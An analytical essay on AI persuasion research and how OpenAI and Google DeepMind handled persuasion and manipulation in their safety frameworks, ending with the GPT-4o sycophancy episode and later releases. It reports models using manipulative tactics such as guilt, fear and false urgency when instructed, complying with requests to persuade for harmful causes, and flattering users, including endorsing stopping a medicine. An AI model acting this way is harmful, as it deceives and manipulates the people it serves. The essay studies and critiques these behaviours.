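Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 in which humans and AIs tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell the people being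 persuaded whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2, debaters by 8.3 and AI models by about 13. Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters' average rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

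The AI did no better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of 54 words, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People also said they had learned less from the slower AI, so restricting chatbots this way would make them somewhat less useful.

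The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Because audiences can't be relied on to catch mistakes, the accuracy of a persuasive chatbot depends mostly on the companies that build and deploy it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Changing behaviour may take different skills from changing opinions, though. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take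 political actions* (2026), as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

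### Manipulative tactics and their success

These experiments measure how much models persuade people, but mostly leave open whether they do so fairly. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

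The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when it was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging outsiders and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore an unreliable guide to how effectively it influences people.

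This complicates pre-deployment evaluations, the tests that developers run before release. Counting manipulative phrases is easy but doesn't show whether they affect anyone. Measuring changes in belief requires thousands of participants, and the result mixes fair persuasion with manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. The model influenced participants most on investments and least on supplements. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures, so a company could test its model honestly on British voters and still know little about its effect on Indian investors.

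### Refusing to persuade

Developers can also train models to refuse. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tests whether a model will try to persuade a user of a given claim, on topics ranging from the merits of cake to recruitment for terrorism. The test records attempts, whether or not they would succeed. In August 2025, several leading models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. Many of these models would agree to talk someone into committing a crime even though they would refuse a direct request for help with it.

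*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models released in the following six months. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped attempting persuasion on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including ones about mass murder, torture and child sexual abuse, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied with 35%. The table shows these results alongside the opinion shifts from Chen and colleagues' second experiment.

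| Company | Average shift in political opinion | Attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Near zero (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 15.6 points (GPT-5) | Near zero (GPT-5.1) |
| Google | 14.7 points (Gemini 3) | Almost every request (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| xAI | 11.8 points (Grok 4) | No result in the February 2026 update |

Gemini's result depends somewhat on the set-up. The model attempted persuasion about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. The rate was 75% when Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Even 25% is well above the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which stayed near zero at every reasoning setting.

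Refusal thus varies by company in a way that persuasiveness doesn't. Two companies got compliance close to zero, so Google's result can't reflect a technical limit that all developers face. Google may have decided to refuse less or failed to check, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Kowal and colleagues found that the compliance rate rose and fell across Gemini releases with no trend, which looks more like neglect than policy, even though Google's safety framework was one of the few to cover manipulation.

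OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still refused only 15–20% of requests involving conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI, up from roughly none. Both companies seem to have trained their models to avoid particular content without much reducing their general willingness to follow hidden instructions to argue for a position.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid people to talk with a chatbot that had been instructed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive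 conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation by 21.

Part of the gap may be due to less exposure to persuasion, since the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. Real chatbots have the same limitation because they can't make users sit through an argument, and Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. A one-point effect would still not be negligible if a company biased a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, reports that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than a point.

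Models seem to have little effect on people's views when they aren't instructed to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that argued a side moved people substantially, while those that only informed them had no detectable effect. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which 160 American users asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the 2026 midterms. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When its memory of past conversations was on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is closer to flattering users than to changing their minds.

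Campaigns, however, do instruct chatbots to persuade. One Democratic firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent more than 3 million AI-driven text messages during the midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If each text went to a different voter and each conversation moved its voter by 10 points, the average shift among everyone who received a text would be about 0.12 points, before any of the effect faded.

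Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies does not carry over to the real world, citing the lack of evidence for it there. The text-message arithmetic and the eight-week experiment both support him, but his conclusion is too confident. An effect of a fraction of a percentage point would be very hard to see in election results, and campaigns have only begun to experiment with AI.

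A large effect in an experiment shows persuasive ability, which isn't harmful in itself. Claude succeeded in raising money for Save the Children, for example, and most people would be glad of that. Whether similar ability does damage elsewhere depends on who directs the chatbot, whether its claims are true and how attached the user is to it. Attachment is the least studied of these. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings their research did not cover.

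## How persuasion entered and left company safety frameworks

OpenAI included persuasion in its first safety framework in December 2023, removed it sixteen months later, and brought back a narrower version in May 2026 in a document written for regulators. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. These revisions show which decisions each company was willing to base on a persuasion test.

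### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI (2023) tracked four risks in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), model autonomy and persuasion. It rated a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion that the model could match at almost no cost. People have to work hard to hold a good one-to-one conversation or make a polished podcast, whereas a model can produce any number of either.

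| Level | What the model can match or do | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | An op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | "Convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | Neither release it nor develop it further |

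OpenAI applied these limits to a model's score after safeguards. It could still release a model that scored High before safeguards if, for example, training the model to refuse certain requests lowered the score to Medium. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

The step from Medium to High is very large. Testers can compare a model with op-eds or ordinary people, but they can't recruit a sample of country-wide change agents, so it is unclear what result would have made a model High. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI out-persuaded both ordinary people and elite debaters. Models like these exceed the benchmark for Medium, which is a typical person's persuasiveness. Whether they would count as High is debatable, but under the 2023 rules OpenAI would have had to decide before each release.

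### How the models scored

OpenAI published its scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-4o, in 2024, it compared the model's political articles and conversations with human ones. It rated the voice version Low risk and the text version just inside Medium. The AI content was no more persuasive than the human content overall, but did better in three of twelve comparisons.

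OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of o1, a reasoning model, with ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Graders compared o1's replies with people's, and o1 scored between the 80th and 90th percentile. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk Medium. In other tests, one model tried to persuade another, for instance by playing a con artist seeking a payment.

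None of these tests could have identified a country-wide change agent. A forum reply is a single message, so a model that beat every human on the forum might do better or worse over a long conversation.

### The removal in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion as a risk. OpenAI narrowed the framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It now tracks an ability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones it failed.

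OpenAI probably didn't remove persuasion for lack of severity, at least at the top of the scale. In 2023 it described Critical persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states, and a model that could do that would easily cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion doesn't clearly fail the newness test either, because OpenAI counts a harm as new if nobody could previously cause it so cheaply, and the 2023 category was based entirely on low cost.

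OpenAI is on firmer ground with the other criteria. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts opinions, but nobody knows how to get from that number to an estimate of severe harm. Persuasion also tends to work slowly and wear off, which gives opponents time to answer. (An election result is much harder to undo than an opinion.)

It is harder to explain why persuasion didn't become one of the framework's new "research categories". OpenAI created these for abilities that fall short of the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and promised to develop better tests for them. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in the same revision but not persuasion, which plainly needed better tests. Parts of the old persuasion category survived. In 2023 it included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). The 2025 version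 covers a model that deceives its overseers, or that uses social engineering while carrying out something like a cyberattack on its own. It no longer covers the danger of a model changing ordinary people's minds on a large scale.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle the risks of persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political uses of its products, and investigations of misuse. It also pointed to its work on standards and state laws for recording where AI-generated content comes from. None of these measures is a test that a model must pass before release.

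### Better monitoring or moved goalposts

The strongest reason for removing persuasion is that some of its worst uses cannot be seen before release. An influence operation might involve hundreds of accounts posing as local residents. A tester with only the model sees that it writes well, while a company monitoring its accounts may notice accounts working together and can ban them. The experiments described earlier also support OpenAI's decision to some extent, since they mix manipulation with fair persuasion, including good explanation, and showed large effects mainly in paid conversations.

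But monitoring doesn't require giving up tests, since OpenAI does both for cyberattacks. Monitoring is also much better at catching hostile customers than faults in OpenAI's own product. If a chatbot became manipulative because users rewarded it for flattering them, there would be no network of suspicious accounts to find.

The move also made OpenAI's conduct harder to check. Before April 2025, an outsider could look up a model's persuasion rating and the rule attached to it. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, accepts that the company's other responses to persuasion are real but notes that they are discretionary. They came with no published thresholds, no actions settled in advance and no public record of successive versions.

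Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Critics can also point to the timing of the change, which came a month after OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later found to be markedly more persuasive than the previous August's version. OpenAI's models had already reached the highest rating at which it could release them, so another increase in persuasiveness might have forced a difficult decision about release.

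The evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework to protect its products is circumstantial. It reorganised most of the framework at the same time, including the nuclear category, where it had no obvious product to protect. It may have sincerely believed its persuasion tests were poor and also been relieved to lose them. Either way, no persuasion score could stop a release under the framework after the change.

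### The clause about rivals

As described earlier, the April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in a tracked area if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. The reasoning is that holding back prevents less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere.

The conditions attached to the clause have some value. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival and share information to back that up. It must also announce the change, so outsiders should be able to tell if it ever uses the clause.

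In the earlier example, a rival's launch raised the loss from waiting from 20 to 40. A company with a clause like this can avoid that loss without breaking its promise, and suffers only any damage the announcement does to its reputation. Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions less publicly. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already present from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not commit to announcing how much this affected the judgment.

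The clause covers only tracked categories, so it has never applied to persuasion. If persuasion had remained a tracked category, OpenAI might have found the clause easy to invoke, because it would only have needed to be more protective than its least careful rival. Several developers' models are about equally persuasive, and some freely downloadable models have few safeguards.

### The return in May 2026

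OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The manipulation category probably comes from the EU code, which names it as one of four risks that signatories must assess, whereas California's law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and property damage.

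OpenAI describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. This is narrower than the 2023 description, which covered any change of belief and mentioned scams and marketing. A companion app that persuades a lonely user not to cancel a subscription would fit the old description much better than the new one.

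OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for the other three risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it judges acceptability partly by reviewing the tiers. Because manipulation has no tiers, OpenAI has published no level of manipulative ability at which it would withhold a model.

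That seems at odds with the EU code, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers. The public document is a summary, so regulators may have seen a fuller version, but OpenAI says it is still in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, which suggests that any tiers are rudimentary.

When OpenAI announced the new document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August 2026 it was rewriting that framework because of cybersecurity, not persuasion. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite followed evidence that a new model, Astra, was nearing the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. A persuasive model can't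 trigger a similar response while the framework has no risk levels for persuasion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has sections on containing, testing and monitoring models but none devoted to persuasion.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe additional harm could reasonably follow.

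The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties this threshold to a release decision, unlike OpenAI's 2026 category. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal body must accept it before Google releases the model to the public. The revision also raised the recommended protection against theft of such a model to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

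Google still labels the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The revision added earlier warning levels for weapons and for models that evade oversight, but not for manipulation. Google decided against more expensive security for manipulative models because the harm comes slowly and society can defend itself. Much the same considerations make persuasion a poor fit for OpenAI's criteria, but Google kept the category and used them to justify lighter precautions.

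The framework gives Google a lot of discretion. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This resembles OpenAI's clause about rivals, but Google doesn't promise to announce such a judgement or to remain more protective than the rival, and its allowance, unlike OpenAI's, covers manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the revision overall but criticises Google for not explaining who can block a deployment.

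Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of one model against the threshold, using 610 people recruited online. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. Google concluded that the model was not close to its alert threshold, which it sets below the critical level, and released it.

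Google can defend that decision under its framework because more manipulative language did not measurably increase influence. But a study of 610 people could easily miss a moderate increase. Akbulut and colleagues later studied the same model with more than sixteen times as many participants, and Google DeepMind (2026) described that line of research as the foundation for its manipulation tests. Comparing each model only with its predecessor could also miss a large increase that built up through several small ones, none of them significant. A fixed threshold should catch this if Google doesn't change it.

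Google's test also did not measure whether Gemini 3 Pro would comply with requests to influence people, only how effectively it could do so. A model can therefore be well below Google's manipulation threshold and still comply with a request to recruit for terrorists. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro usually complied with requests to persuade, even for clearly harmful causes. Outside testers hired by Google sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful answers. The two results may differ because of how the testers phrased their requests or what they counted as harmful.

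In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from Google's 217-page safety report on the newer model of that name. The quoted summary lists the thresholds that Google could not rule out the model approaching, which concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade oversight. Manipulation isn't on the list, so Google apparently judged that Argon, although much more capable than earlier Gemini models, was still some distance from the manipulation threshold.

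### Other developers

At the end of 2025, METR found a manipulation category only in Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's safety frameworks, not in Anthropic's or Meta's. Meta's framework indirectly influenced OpenAI's decision, since OpenAI based its five criteria partly on it. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has since published a separate framework for regulators, according to the GovAI review.

Other companies added manipulation soon after METR's count. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August, divided the company's main risks into malicious use and loss of control. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assesses harmful manipulation as a separate dangerous capability, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February, also includes manipulation among its capability thresholds. The EU had already published its code by then, so it is hard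 to know whether the companies would have chosen the category on their own.

### Which risks companies choose

Maynard's July 2026 paper, which he rewrote from a draft by Anthropic's model Fable 5, tries to explain such choices by comparing safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta since 2023. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". Risks that are acute and easy to quantify appear in both kinds of document. He finds that companies describe manipulation fluently when the law requires it but leave it out of most of the frameworks they write voluntarily.

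Maynard proposes four filters that decide which risks survive in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Persuasion does badly on all of them:

- *Measurability.* Testers can measure a shift in opinion, but the harm depends on who uses the model and for what.
- *Severity.* Lost trust or a distorted election doesn't translate easily into deaths or dollars.
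- *Auditability.* An outside auditor can rerun a set of biology questions in an afternoon, but would need hundreds of volunteers to repeat a persuasion study.
- *Competitive cost.* Few customers want help with nerve agents, so blocking it costs little. Nearly all of them want a model that explains things convincingly.

The last of these is the most troubling, because it would lead a company to neglect the risks of the abilities its business depends on. But the filters overlap so much for persuasion that OpenAI's decision can't show which one mattered. A company would have dropped the category whether it cared only about rigorous measurement or only about sales.

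Google is of limited use as a comparison. It added manipulation to its framework despite facing the same measurement problems and a similar competitive disadvantage, but it did so two months after the EU published the code. According to the GovAI review, Google has not written a separate compliance document, so its one framework has to serve as both safety policy and compliance document. The best evidence for Maynard's view is still OpenAI, which judged persuasion unsuitable for its own framework in 2025 and then covered manipulation in another document. Maynard sees little sign that the risk had suddenly grown in between. He may be understating how much evidence of AI persuasion appeared that year, but OpenAI said it wrote the document to meet legal requirements.

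### Whether persuasion ever delayed a release

No model is known to have been withheld because it scored High on persuasion. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that its models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, which until then included persuasion. So no model triggered the rule against releasing High models during the sixteen months it covered persuasion.

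The closest thing to a delay came in February 2025, when OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT but kept the underlying model out of its API, which other businesses use to build on its models. It said in the system card that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. Its worry about the API makes sense, because a business customer could have used the model to write persuasive material in bulk.

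OpenAI had rated its deep research model Medium for persuasion, so its rules allowed a full release. Keeping the model out of the API was a judgement call, but OpenAI might not have considered it if its framework hadn't committed the company to testing for persuasion. In June 2025, two months after dropping the persuasion category, OpenAI made deep research models available through the API.

A safety commitment may have delayed the API release of deep research by about four months. But days after publishing the deep research system card, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 through the API, although it had also rated that model Medium for persuasion. Deep research was also expensive to run, and the company may not have been ready to sell it to businesses anyway. To settle the matter, one would need to know what API launch date OpenAI had planned before the persuasion results came in.

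## Releases where concerns about manipulation met usage targets

In April 2025, the month it dropped persuasion from its safety framework, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. For this release and the ones that followed, it matters who objected, who decided, and what the company would have released without safety concerns.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

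Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly by having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI tentatively concluded that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

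*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation of the decision, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

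OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. The company's Model Spec discouraged flattery, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI did not require its models to pass one before release. It therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions, and it released the model based on the metrics.

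OpenAI finished releasing HH, a new version of ChatGPT's model, on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one person reported on Reddit that it had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

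### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed the problem but never entered it in a formal test report. But if the newspaper is right, staff had identified the problem before the launch, and it is harder to excuse the decision by saying that OpenAI overlooked it.

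The accounts also describe the replacement differently. OpenAI said it went back to a version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a version from late March, known as GG, and it was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had said in a post made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GG is probably the unusually persuasive March version that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested.

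OpenAI's account also makes training on users' reactions sound newer than it was. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. According to the passages ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions that relied heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices for later updates because the model was so popular, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

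Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times names the person who approved the launch. OpenAI went ahead despite the objections, so they didn't constrain the release. Safety may have played a part in the withdrawal, but OpenAI would probably have withdrawn the product anyway because users were mocking it. Returning to the earlier version, GG, was an easy way to end the embarrassment, but it left hundreds of millions of people with a model that Altman himself considered too flattering.

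Some of the most serious harm also had little to do with HH. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH's release, and took his life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have had a crisis without the chatbot.

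### The promise to block launches

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's personality, as well as deception, hallucination and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a release. It would do so based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered whether a model might help malicious users.

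The promise would have covered HH, but it sets no threshold, doesn't name anyone with the power to block a launch, and depends on objections that outsiders rarely hear about. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, also said that future training would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but users can remain satisfied for years with a model that flatters them.

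The ideal test of OpenAI's promise would be a model that testers distrust even though users love it. No later launch is known to fit that description exactly, but several provide evidence about whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

### GPT-5 and Code Orange

GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less flattering and pushed back more against delusions. On a set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 14.5 for the prevalence of sycophancy, while GPT-5's main version scored 5.2 (64% lower) and its reasoning version scored 4 (72% lower), according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*.

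Even without any worry about sycophancy, OpenAI would surely have launched a new flagship model that summer, but it might well have launched a more flattering one. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores are therefore decent evidence that the April episode changed a product. Some users, however, found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but protests led it to restore the older, more flattering model to paying customers within days. It later explained that these customers wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

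On 3 October, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, by the company's own measure, this version cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI also introduced a test for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT with this release. From a sample of conversations, it estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time.

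The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Setting that goal didn't break OpenAI's promise. The company could attract 5% more users by making answers faster, and a goal for the number of users is less worrying than one for the hours each person spends. But Turley had linked the competitive problem to the safer model, so making that model warmer was an obvious way to reach the goal. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended attention to return rates by saying that people come back to a useful product. Users also came back more often to HH, so a high return rate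 can result from flattery as well as usefulness.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful about heavy use. It had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, in which case the most active users are also the ones who most need protection.

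The commercial pressure continued into December, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday. The Journal article quoted by ziyunli compares the user signals mentioned in Altman's memo with those used to train GPT-4o. OpenAI has also said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

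The warmer models do not seem to have brought the old problem back. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI had a motive to go further, since ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The growth goal thus influenced the models' tone without undoing most of the safety improvement. By November, however, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which might have restrained it even if it had made no safety commitments.

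### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: the newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

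The Wall Street Journal reported another reason for retiring GPT-4o, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. The company had credited GPT-4o with big increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In the week before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing.

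Some customers objected strongly. One man told the Journal that his conversations with GPT-4o had dissuaded him from suicide, and he called its removal evil. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep the model. OpenAI might reasonably have worried that a sudden withdrawal would hurt the people it was trying to protect.

OpenAI would probably have retired GPT-4o eventually even without safety concerns, since it retired several other old models on the same day. Those concerns may have brought the date forward, but OpenAI had much less to lose by removing the model in February than in August, when far more people still used it. The company also left GPT-4o available to outside developers through its API, and some users were already using it to build their own versions. If safety had been the main reason, OpenAI would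 probably have restricted the API too, or at least barred companion apps from using the model.

### Tests and launches in 2026

OpenAI's later system cards contain more about mental health than about flattery. The safety section of *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, has results for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but no separate score for sycophancy. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has sections on deceiving users but none on sycophancy. Testing for emotional reliance gets closer to the most serious harm than counting compliments does, but a model could pass such a test and still tell a man that his restaurant will succeed when it is bound to fail.

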